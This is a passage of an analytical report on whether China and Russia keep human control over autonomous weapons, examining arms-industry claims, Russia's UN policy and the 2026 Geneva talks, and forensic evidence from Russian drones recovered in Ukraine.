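Zeng Yi, a senior executive at Norinco, one of China's largest arms companies, predicted in October 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025 and that people would not fight on future battlefields. He was speaking at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. American writers have often quoted him as evidence of where China is heading.

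Whether he was right depends partly on the definition. Some weapons have selected and attacked targets by themselves for decades. In the 1990s China bought one of them from Israel, the Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. If such weapons count, autonomous weapons were fairly common before Zeng spoke. If he meant machines that hunt people and vehicles without human approval, there is no public evidence that they had become common in the PLA by the end of 2025, and China's exports had not reached that point. The battlefields without people that he predicted certainly do not exist yet.

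As far as anyone outside China can tell, the forecast looks wrong. It was also weak evidence of policy, because Zeng was predicting the future of a market in which his company hoped to sell. His words still carry more weight than a private salesman's, since the state owns Norinco. The company has continued to promote military AI, displaying a strike system and a brigade equipped with AI at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, according to Defense One (2025). As with the Blowfish, the descriptions of their capabilities come from the manufacturer.

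### What the swarm displays reveal about operators

China has since displayed a lot of unmanned equipment. The *Foreign Affairs* article lists ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and jets meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft among the exhibits at the September 2025 Victory Day parade. A parade, like exercise footage, shows almost nothing about who controls the equipment in battle.

According to the Lieber Institute, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated the full operating cycle of its Atlas drone swarm in March 2026, with a single operator directing up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The company claimed that its software could distinguish targets, assign tasks, adjust the formation and carry out precision strikes autonomously.

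One person can't steer 96 aircraft, so the software must do nearly all of the flying. If each drone found a target and the operator spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks would take 16 minutes, which might be too long in a real battle. The operator could instead approve a list of targets before launch, which would keep a person in the loop, or give one order to attack everything of a certain type within an area, which would be bounded delegation if the area and the time were tight enough. The software could also choose and attack targets itself while the operator watched the screen. The ratio of one to 96 rules out close supervision of each strike at speed, but it doesn't show which of these arrangements is used.

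American military writers tend to stress what such swarms might become capable of. T2COM (2025), a paper from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, says that swarms will "potentially" reduce the demands on PLA operators and enable autonomous decisions. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice of an article in The Diplomat, goes further, describing PLA-linked research on lethal swarms that would strike with minimal human oversight in urban combat, possibly in Taiwan.

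That research counts against the more reassuring reading of Chinese practice, and it is more specific than most of the other evidence against it. Bounded delegation is also hardest to justify in a city, because a commander can't predict who will walk into a street. If the PLA adopted such swarms and let them choose targets among people there, it would be close to abandoning human control. So far, the evidence shows only that researchers are studying the idea. CSET found a similar split in 2021, when some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons while laboratories with military ties were working on target recognition and fire control.

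The PLA publicity piece *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (China Military Online, August 2026) presents footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and drones as "manned-unmanned coordination". Viewers can tell from this label that soldiers took part, but not whether the robots were armed or whether a soldier had to approve a robot's shot.

A *PLA Daily* report of 16 October 2026 describes the roles in more detail. At the digital training center of a Rocket Force brigade, a commander learns that an unidentified aircraft is approaching at an altitude of 1,000 meters. Operators combine the data on touchscreens. The commander judges the threat to be high and puts a combat unit on full alert. An order goes out to jam the aircraft, but the jamming fails. The report describes AI mainly as a training aid. The brigade used it to upgrade the simulator, which has a computer-controlled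 enemy designed to outwit the soldiers, and software then identifies which team reacted too slowly. Also at the center, soldiers wearing headsets pilot drones around obstacles by hand.

The newspaper would be unlikely to print a scene in which a machine ignored its commander, so the story is better evidence of what the PLA wants its soldiers to admire than of how every brigade operates. The reporters describe the aircraft closing to one kilometer, a gun sight locking on to it, and the system correcting the aim for wind and humidity. They leave out the most useful details, which are who fired and whether anyone had to give the order.

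## Reading Russia's policy and its conduct at the UN talks

Russia has been blunter than China, which proposes a treaty that would ban almost nothing, and opposes any new treaty. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that it saw no convincing reason to restrict autonomous weapons immediately or to adapt humanitarian law to them. But Russia also called human control "an important constrainer", so quoting only the first statement would misrepresent its policy.

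According to the submission, people remain responsible for the use of force, and the official who gives a weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for what it does. That official should understand how the weapon works and must decide whether and how to use it. Russia argues that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. It holds that each state may choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control and may ensure control "by means other than direct control".

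Russia rejects "meaningful human control", which other states have promoted as a common standard, because it says the phrase has no general relation to law. It also points out that Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons but not to publish the results. Without published results, foreign governments couldn't tell whether Russia kept strict rules or almost none.

Russia defines an autonomous weapon narrowly, as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that works "without any involvement of the operator". The tank-hunting drone from earlier sections might fall outside this definition. Russia could call it ordnance because it destroys itself in the attack, and could say that an operator was involved because a soldier launches it and sets its search area. Russia also says that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for immediate limits.

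### Measures that need nobody watching

Russia lists eight means by which a state can exercise control. Applied to the drone, they look like this:

| Measure on Russia's list | On the tank-hunting drone | Must someone watch the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater reliability and fault tolerance | Engineers make its software less likely to fail | No |
| Limits on types of target | It may attack only tanks | No |
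| Limits on duration, area and scale | It searches one stretch of riverbank for forty minutes | No |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | Someone calls it off | Yes, if a person is to intervene |
| Testing in a real operating environment | The army tries it in mud, smoke and jamming | No |
| Admitting only trained people to control it | The soldier passes a course | No |
| Control over production | Inspectors check the parts and the finished drone | No |
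| Control over sorting and disposal | The army keeps track of old drones and scraps them | No |

Seven of the eight items on the list can be met without anyone watching the strike. But delegating to a weapon within bounds means limiting its targets, area and time of operation, and the Pentagon's directive relies on such limits too. The lack of live supervision alone therefore doesn't show that the list is a cover for abandoning human control.

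Russia doesn't say how many of the measures on its list a state must take, which is the main weakness of its policy. Training and factory inspections are sensible, but an army could do both and still launch a drone with no limit on where it flew or what it hit. The list can be read as counting that as human control, in which case Russia's policy would permit what this report calls abandonment. It can also be read as always requiring limits on target, area and time, which would make the policy close to the American one.

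Russia comes closest to a firm requirement when it writes that a weapon's control system "should provide for" intervention, including complete deactivation, by a human operator "or the upper-level control system". That upper-level system could be a command post staffed by officers, or it could be software that supervises a swarm without human involvement. The English text is an unofficial translation, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Elsewhere Russia recommends that operators monitor such weapons continuously and be able to stop a mission. This would put a human on the loop, but Russia says only that it "could be effective".

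In a 2026 working paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation repeats the eight measures almost word for word. It also objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into international discussions, because it considers them subjective. Russia therefore treats reliability as a way to keep control but doesn't want other states to discuss it. The most likely explanation is that Russia is willing to make its weapons reliable but not to let foreigners judge whether it has succeeded.

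One passage in the 2024 submission sounds like Robert Work's forecast that authoritarian regimes would come to see their own soldiers as the weak link. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm caused by operators' errors, which it traces partly to the operators' "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". This could mean that a machine won't kill out of hatred, or that it won't refuse an unlawful order. The passage may be a sign that Moscow distrusts its soldiers, but Russia still wants an official to choose the mission and answer for it.

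Russia also has a policy for its own forces, the 2022 *Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces* on developing and using weapons with AI. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that it sets out internal guidelines for human accountability in AI-enabled platforms, and that Russia's national AI strategy to 2030 reinforces the same framework. Guidelines written for an army would normally be better evidence than a paper written for diplomats, but Mako quotes no clause from the concept. His description doesn't establish whether an officer must approve each strike, who reviews a weapon before it enters service, or what happens to a commander who ignores the rules. The American directive specifies in detail who reviews a weapon before it enters service.

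Mako finds it ironic that Russia stresses legal responsibility while its forces flagrantly disregard the law in Ukraine. In his example, Russian operators deliberately hunted civilians with drones that they steered by fiber-optic cable, so humans remained in control and could break off the attack at any moment. Such attacks are very strong evidence that Russia does not respect the law, and they cast doubt on its promise that officials answer for the force they order, but they are not evidence that Russia lets machines choose whom to kill.

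### From a blocked agenda to "elaborate"

Russia had long opposed new rules when the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The previous review conference, in 2021, also failed to agree on rules, notably because of Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. In September 2026, three diplomats told Reuters' Le Poidevin that opposition from the same two countries had put the expert group's text in doubt. The group adopted the text only after the deletions described earlier. In October, Russia's foreign ministry rejected the efforts of "radically minded states", as reported in Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026). The ministry's arms control head, Oleg Postnikov, said that the United States likewise rejected any limits, according to RT's *МИД: Россия не видит оснований для немедленного запрета автономного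 оружия* (2026).

The first dispute at the conference was about who could speak. The night before, Magnus Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to statements by observers, including the European Union. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so his account needs checking, but Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday in a dispute over observers' rights.

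Russia had made similar demands before, which suggests that it did not invent this objection to stop the treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* records Russia insisting that each nongovernmental body speak only once, informally, and only after states had finished discussing every agenda item. The objection in November took up conference time, whether or not Russia intended it to.

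The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters story from the opening day, reported that most of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiating a legally binding agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Løvold reports that about a dozen states backed that deadline, while a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

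No vote tested that majority, so its exact size is uncertain. A year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, 46 countries had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. A majority of the parties would be 65. Under the consensus rule in Geneva, Russia could block negotiations however many countries supported them. The convention also offers a route in which one country cannot veto the start of negotiations. If a state proposes a protocol in writing and at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

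NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed a longer process, with five years of talks on optional guidelines rather than binding rules.

The fullest account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Much of it took place behind closed doors, and he is the only source for most of the intermediate drafts:

| When | Wording under discussion | What changed |
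|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point, with majority support |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | The text would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
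| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol disappeared |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text left open whether the result would be binding |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

The alternative verb that appeared on Thursday would have changed very little. According to a CCW (2025) document, the expert group already had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, so keeping those words would have meant continuing the same work.

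By Friday, according to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation was reportedly saying he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The majority then gave up one demand after another to get Russia and the United States to agree. At about 2:00 in the morning, they offered a text that called for negotiations but no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. The delegates announced the deal at 4:30.

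Other sources support the main points of this story. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper with no obvious reason to favor the campaigners, reported that Russia, the United States, Israel and some others considered the demands premature and excessive.

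EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) examined a draft of the UN's final report and found that it did not attribute the deadlock to any government. That is normal for a text that every government must accept, so the omission neither supports nor undermines Løvold's account of which words Russia refused. His account remains plausible but secondhand.

The United States' share of the blame is harder to judge. Løvold describes Russia and the United States gradually weakening the text together, but attributes the final objections only to Russia. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". The five-year plan shows that Washington wanted a weaker result than the majority did. It is unknown whether Washington would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own, because under consensus a delegation that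 dislikes a draft can stay quiet if it expects another to reject it.

The final mandate has a little more substance than the campaigners suggest. The group is now to "elaborate" an instrument, whereas the old mandate covered only elements of one. That verb doesn't rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019, in the Russian-sponsored resolution that started the talks that produced the UN's cybercrime treaty. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva text leaves the legal form undecided. Any country can still veto whatever the group produces.

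### What opposition to a treaty proves

Russia may have refused negotiations because it wants to use weapons that nobody controls. That would give it a strong reason to keep "prohibitions and restrictions" out of the mandate. The two o'clock text required consensus, so Russia could have entered the talks and vetoed any rule it disliked. This suspicion is harder to dismiss because Russia reportedly refused even to negotiate about prohibitions despite having that veto.

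But a government that kept an officer in charge of every weapon might also have refused. Once negotiations start, a state damages its diplomatic standing each time it blocks a draft, and the majority can take an unfinished text to another forum. A general who accepted limits of forty minutes and one riverbank might still not want foreign governments to set those limits during a war. The wish to keep the freedom to develop weapons, which the Associated Press attributes to both Russia and the United States, is enough to explain the refusal.

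Russia's general resistance to new law explains much of the rest. It has argued for years that humanitarian law is sufficient. In its 2026 working paper, Russia said that discussing restrictions would be premature until states agreed on basic terms. In September it did not block the experts' rough characterization of autonomous weapons, but two months later, on the opening day, its foreign ministry repeated that further limits would be premature, RT reported. The missing definition was therefore probably not Russia's main objection, though a rough characterization is less than the full definition it had asked for.

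Russia does support some new international law. It led the campaign for the cybercrime treaty, and with China it has proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. It seems to resist rules that would constrain weapons it values, especially rules written by other countries. This attitude is common among military powers, and it provides little evidence of how much autonomy Russian commanders give their machines.

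The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze offers another explanation in *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), connecting Russia's stance in the Geneva debate to its identity as a great power. On this view, Russia cares about who makes the rules as well as what they permit. A forum that works by consensus suits such a country because the other members can't adopt anything without its agreement.

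Russia's 2026 working paper fits this explanation well. In it, Russia calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI "destructive" because a narrow circle of countries would devise standards there and impose them on everyone else. Russia says this would give one group of states complete freedom of action while holding back "undesirable" countries. The summits produce no binding law, so resistance to treaties can't explain the hostility. The dispute over observers also fits. Letting the European Union speak in Geneva wouldn't affect what Russian drones may attack, but it matters to a government that thinks only states, and above all powerful ones, should have a say.

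Russia's concern for status explains less about the last night of the conference. A great power can also show its status by leading a treaty, as Russia did on cybercrime, so concern for status alone didn't require Russia to refuse the word "prohibitions". A government that simply wants no limits can also use complaints about unfair standards, particularly when it is courting developing countries, whose equal access to AI Russia promises to defend. Russia most likely wanted both to keep its freedom to develop weapons and to stop others from setting the terms, and it could want both without planning to abandon human control.

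The American record is a reason not to draw a stronger conclusion about Russia. The United States voted with Russia against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, reportedly helped remove safeguards from the expert group's report in September, and opposed binding rules in November. If this conduct proved that Russia meant to let machines kill without human limits, it would prove the same of the United States. American officials would reply that they prefer national rules, existing law and flexibility. Russia gives much the same reasons, so an analyst who accepts them from the United States can't treat them as an admission of intent when Russia gives them.

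This doesn't make the United States and Russia equally trustworthy. Postnikov exaggerated when he said that the United States rejects any limits, since it supports nonbinding guidelines and has a public directive that sets binding requirements for its own armed forces. Russia's submission, by contrast, lists eight measures without obliging anyone to adopt any particular one. That difference, rather than the vote in Geneva, would support an American argument that Russia is more permissive.

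## Examining Russian drones recovered in Ukraine

Some Russian drones land in Ukraine without exploding. Ukrainian engineers open them, list the parts and sometimes read the software. Of the public evidence about China and Russia, this comes closest to showing what a military does in combat, rather than what it publishes, buys or tells diplomats. Russian doctrine leaves authority and responsibility with human commanders, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A recovered drone can show whether anyone could still exercise that authority after launch.

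### From wreckage to autonomy

When a drone comes down in a field with its warhead intact, investigators want to know whether its computer was for navigation, terminal guidance or choosing targets. The same computer could do all of these jobs. No single find settles the matter:

| Find | What it shows by itself | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI computer | The drone could have recognized objects in flight | The computer only navigated, or helped a pilot aim |
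| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite signals | It then flew to fixed coordinates, or a pilot took over |
| Recognition software | Developers trained it to pick out certain objects | It marked objects on a screen for a pilot to choose from |
| No radio link | Nobody could steer or stop the drone by radio | It trailed a fiber-optic cable, or flew to fixed coordinates |
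| Flight behavior, such as circling before a dive | Someone or something reacted to what was below | A pilot was watching |

The AI computer, the part of a recovered drone that gets the most attention, proves little on its own about whether a human chose the target. In June 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military electronics expert known as Flash, published photos of a downed Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia also builds as the Geran. It carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by the American company Nvidia. Litnarovych (2025) reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that it also had a direct radio control link from Russia. Someone in Russia could have watched the video and chosen the target, with the computer only helping to hit it.

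The type of computer in a drone shows more about what the drone was built to do than the presence of a computer alone. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, explains that a board the size of a credit card is enough for a drone to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, a method American Tomahawk missiles already used in the 1980s. According to the study, a module called Susanin does this in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and a cheaper drone called the Molniya. Boards of similar power can also keep a drone on a target that an operator has selected. The more expensive Jetson can detect and classify possible targets, so finding one in a cheap drone suggests that the builders wanted more than navigation, though it doesn't show that they got it to work.

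The finds are much stronger evidence in combination, because each can rule out an innocent explanation for another. If a drone has a camera but no way to send pictures home, the pictures must be for its own computer. If the computer also holds software trained on trucks, navigation is an unlikely explanation, since a drone doesn't need to recognize trucks to navigate. Investigators would still want the code that connects recognition to attack. Recognition software typically draws a box around an object and gives it a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.8". Separate code then makes the drone dive, either immediately or after a person's command. Finding code that triggers the dive immediately, on a drone with no communication link of any kind, would be about the best proof of autonomous targeting that wreckage can provide.

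Even then, the investigators might not know what the crew had ordered the drone to do. The limits on area, time and target could be stored in the drone's memory, stored on a laptop in Russia, or not recorded at all.

A drone's flight behavior can be evidence for or against autonomy. ZALA Aero said its Lancet attack drone had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage of one such strike thought the maneuvers looked like a human pilot's, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington research organization CSIS. A Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach, but he switches it on himself.

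### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U is a small propeller drone that soldiers launch from a catapult. It carries a warhead of about three kilograms, and estimates of its battery range vary from 40 to 80 kilometers. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, first noticed it at a display in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. Its first known use in combat was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

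HUR published its findings on 9 June 2025. It said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone had a Jetson Orin but only one satellite navigation module, which HUR took as a sign that the Russians no longer relied on signals that Ukraine could jam. HUR thought it probably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs. The claim about targeting seems to be weaker in HUR's online database of weapon parts. In the version quoted by SMG Conferences, a trade events company, the entry says the V2U can detect and recognize objects, with "automatic targeting possible".

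HUR also found a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* (2025) reported that a pilot could use the modem to fly the drone using its camera feed. The V2U of early 2025 therefore resembled the tank-hunting drone from the earlier example, which could operate with a human in, on or out of the loop depending on a setting and a signal.

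Bondar's report, published in April 2026, appears to contradict this. She writes that intercepted V2Us lack the parts an operator would need to control them, and concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Most of the conflict arises because HUR was describing an earlier version of the drone, while Bondar bases her conclusion mainly on a later one. According to Bondar, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had neither a modem nor any other external communication system.

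The dates also weaken the best-known story about the V2U. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven of the drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. They apparently detected vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle, and then dived. Bondar cites the attack as a case in which the drones left a planned mission and selected new targets as a group. If so, it is the closest thing to abandoning human control in the public record, because the drones would have exceeded whatever limits their crew had set.

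But the attack came before the first V2Us without modems appeared. Every V2U in Bondar's account that Ukraine recovered within two months of the attack had a link through which a pilot could have seen the market and ordered the strike. An observer on the ground also can't see a drone's mission plan, so the claim that the drones departed from their plan is an inference from how they flew.

The Long War Journal offers two explanations that assume the drones chose their own targets. The software may have been unable to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which would mean Russia was using an unreliable weapon. Or the Russians may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets, since soldiers on both sides drive them, in which case the drones did what people intended. Nothing published about the attack rules out either explanation, or the possibility that a pilot chose the targets.

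The later version is better evidence because, without the modem, nobody could approve or stop an attack by radio, which puts the human out of the loop. The missing modem doesn't by itself show that the drone chose its targets, since it could have been flying to coordinates that someone had entered. But Bondar reports that the V2U uses YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images, to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would have little use for object detection.

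She adds that the software works by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying objects. This is puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it detects. The difference matters for civilians because developers could program software that labels objects to ignore anything it labels a bus, but they could not do this with software that reacts to any cluster of moving shapes.

Bondar worked from open sources, including more than 150 Telegram channels, and from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. Her "likely" seems right for the drones of late 2025, though the word is sometimes missing from the chapter on the V2U. She is more careful about swarming. The drones have differently colored markings on their wings, and she thinks they may use their cameras to recognize one another, but she calls this "inferential". The Long War Journal had assumed they could also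 communicate over their modems or Wi-Fi. Either way, drones that can keep formation don't necessarily choose their own targets.

The limits that a V2U's crew sets are still unknown. Its batteries limit each flight to an hour at most, but it can pass many villages in that time. A crew would be practicing bounded delegation if it restricted the drone to armored vehicles along one road, but would be close to abandoning control if it launched the drone toward the Ukrainian rear to attack whatever the drone recognized. The wreckage might look the same in both cases.

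### The strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that software had guided the drone without a pilot (Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

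The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russian volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. In the usual version, an operator locks onto a target on the video, and simple software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. The software follows whatever stands out and moves. It can't tell a tank from a tractor, but it doesn't have to because the operator has already chosen the target.

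The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia worked differently, according to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. People programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it got close, it was supposed to choose its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks" in Kramer's words. Investigators said its Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures it used to stay on course. They also said they could read code showing what kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks.

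Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. A piloted drone has to send video to its pilot, so the lack of transmissions is good evidence against radio control. The drones could still have been controlled through fiber-optic cables, which carry video without a radio signal, but a cable would leave a spool in the wreckage, and neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions one.

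The reporters could check only part of this themselves:

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of this kind carry Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Ukrainian investigators | The reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type |
| The drones had no antennas | Ukrainian investigators | The reporters saw debris from the same two drones |
| None of the group was transmitting | Ukrainian military | None reported |
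| The code showed that the drone was trained on propane tanks | Ukrainian officials | None reported |
| People chose the gas station and the drone was to choose the tanks | Ukrainian officials and experts | None reported |

Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Which drone's computer the investigators read is also unclear. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the computer they read came from another drone, the conclusion about the fatal one rests on the assumption that both had the same software. That assumption is reasonable for drones in the same series of tests.

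The headline says that AI guided the drone "entirely", which is a stronger claim than the article makes. Bondar told the Times that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. She called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The computer is good evidence of an experiment, but the missing antennas and the code distinguish these drones from the Shahed that had both a Jetson and a pilot.

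The Ukrainian experts also differed widely in how they described the weapon. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, said machines "are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov's description fits the reported facts better, because people had decided to strike that gas station before the drone took off.

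The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station. It never reached its target, so nobody saw what it would have hit. Investigators used the code and other drones to infer its choice of target. The three victims died because the drone navigated badly, and no account suggests that its software had picked them out. A missile with fixed coordinates could have killed them the same way by hitting the same wall.

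The people who launched the drone chose one place, and the software's training restricted the drone to certain objects there. If they knew about the propane tanks and meant to hit them, the drone only had to find the right spot within a target they had already picked. The tanks at one named gas station might well count as a specific target group under the Pentagon's directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the operators had told it to find any propane tank in the district, it would clearly have been autonomous. Bounded delegation therefore describes the reported mission better than abandonment of human control, assuming the drone would have broken off or crashed harmlessly if it found no tanks. No published account covers that case.

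The researcher Anna Nadibaidze argues in Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) that the "killer robot" framing misses what matters about the strike. The choice of target, which people made, seems more troubling than the choice of aim point. Local air defense officials say that Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and on military recruitment centers. A recruitment center may be a lawful target, but a gas station in a city usually isn't unless it serves the military.

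### What has changed since June 2025

A week before HUR published its findings on the V2U, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organization, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). It argued that a revolution in AI drones was still some way off and found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used such drones at scale. Its best evidence was that simpler technology kept failing. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said that the cameras on small piloted drones couldn't recognize targets at 500 meters.

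Both armies had meanwhile turned to fiber-optic drones, which unspool a thin cable as they fly, so jammers can't cut the connection and the pilot keeps a clear picture. The Russian army's first successful large-scale response to jamming thus kept a human pilot flying the drone, which is evidence against the view that Russia prefers machines to soldiers.

One figure in the same paper fits poorly with its conclusion. The paper reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 swarm drones a day, in test groups of two to six, and that the drones chose targets and needed no operator to authorize the strike. This description matches the V2U. At that rate Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 a month, more than the roughly 400 Lancets that Bondar reports for September 2025. The estimate seems to have come from Beskrestnov alone, and since V2Us still had modems then, a pilot may have controlled some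 of those strikes. But if the estimate is roughly right, the program was larger than the word "tests" suggests.

The paper's account of *terminal guidance* is now out of date. According to Bondar, all mass-produced versions of the Molniya now come with basic homing software, and Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. An operator still chooses the target for these drones.

The evidence for autonomous *target selection* has improved more than the scale of its use has grown. In June 2025 the case that Russian drones chose their own targets depended on drones with modems and one expert's account of how they flew. By the end of that year Ukraine had recovered V2Us with no communications link. In 2026 it found Molniyas with cameras and AI computers but no antennas, and it says Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. The technology has thus spread from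 the specialized V2U to the Molniya, which Russia already builds in large numbers. Yet Kramer still calls the system in the Zaporizhzhia drone "experimental", and Meduza wrote in August 2026 that machine vision had until then worked at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War was probably right about the narrower question of scale, and may still be.

There is less evidence about larger weapons. In August 2026 HUR reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings dated the module to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. This is good evidence of smuggling but, for the same reason as in the Shahed, much weaker evidence about targeting. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia keeps revising the Geran while using it, so findings about that drone may also go out of date quickly.

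Molfar and AIN think Russia is deliberately moving toward long-range weapons that find, classify and hit targets alone, and they give a plausible military reason. A missile with fixed coordinates can't hit a moving train or convoy far behind the front, and steering it there by hand requires a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays. A weapon that can search an area by itself needs neither. They add that even a 25 percent error rate wouldn't matter if there were enough weapons. At that rate, 25 out of a hundred drones might strike the wrong thing and harm the people there. The calculation is the study's own, so it isn't evidence of what error rate Russian commanders accept.

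### Attacks on civilians under full human control

Russia has killed far more civilians with weapons that people controlled than with the kind used in Zaporizhzhia, so the deaths there are not proof of what happens when machines replace human control. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025, an average of 11 a week, according to UN human rights monitors. The figure includes these drones regardless of how they were guided, but people were still flying most of them that year.

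Some of those pilots have committed war crimes by deliberately attacking civilians, as in the cable-guided attacks that Gerald Mako described. Such a pilot is a human in the loop by any definition, and has better information and more time to stop an attack than an officer who approves a list of targets from a software system.

Civilian deaths therefore can't show whether Russia is abandoning human control. The number would rise if Russia released drones that nobody controlled, but it would also rise if Russia trained more pilots to hunt people. A wrecked market or a burned ambulance is ambiguous for the same reason. A strike is evidence about control only if there is some further sign, such as a drone without a link to an operator or a target that no commander would have wanted.

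More human control wouldn't necessarily have protected the people in these attacks. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should one day be required to have AI, because a drone that can detect what it is about to hit is safer than a shell that can't. Software that kept a drone from diving at pedestrians would be better than a pilot who is looking for them. But the army that commands the pilot also decides what the software is trained to find, and Russia reportedly trained its software to find propane tanks at gas stations.

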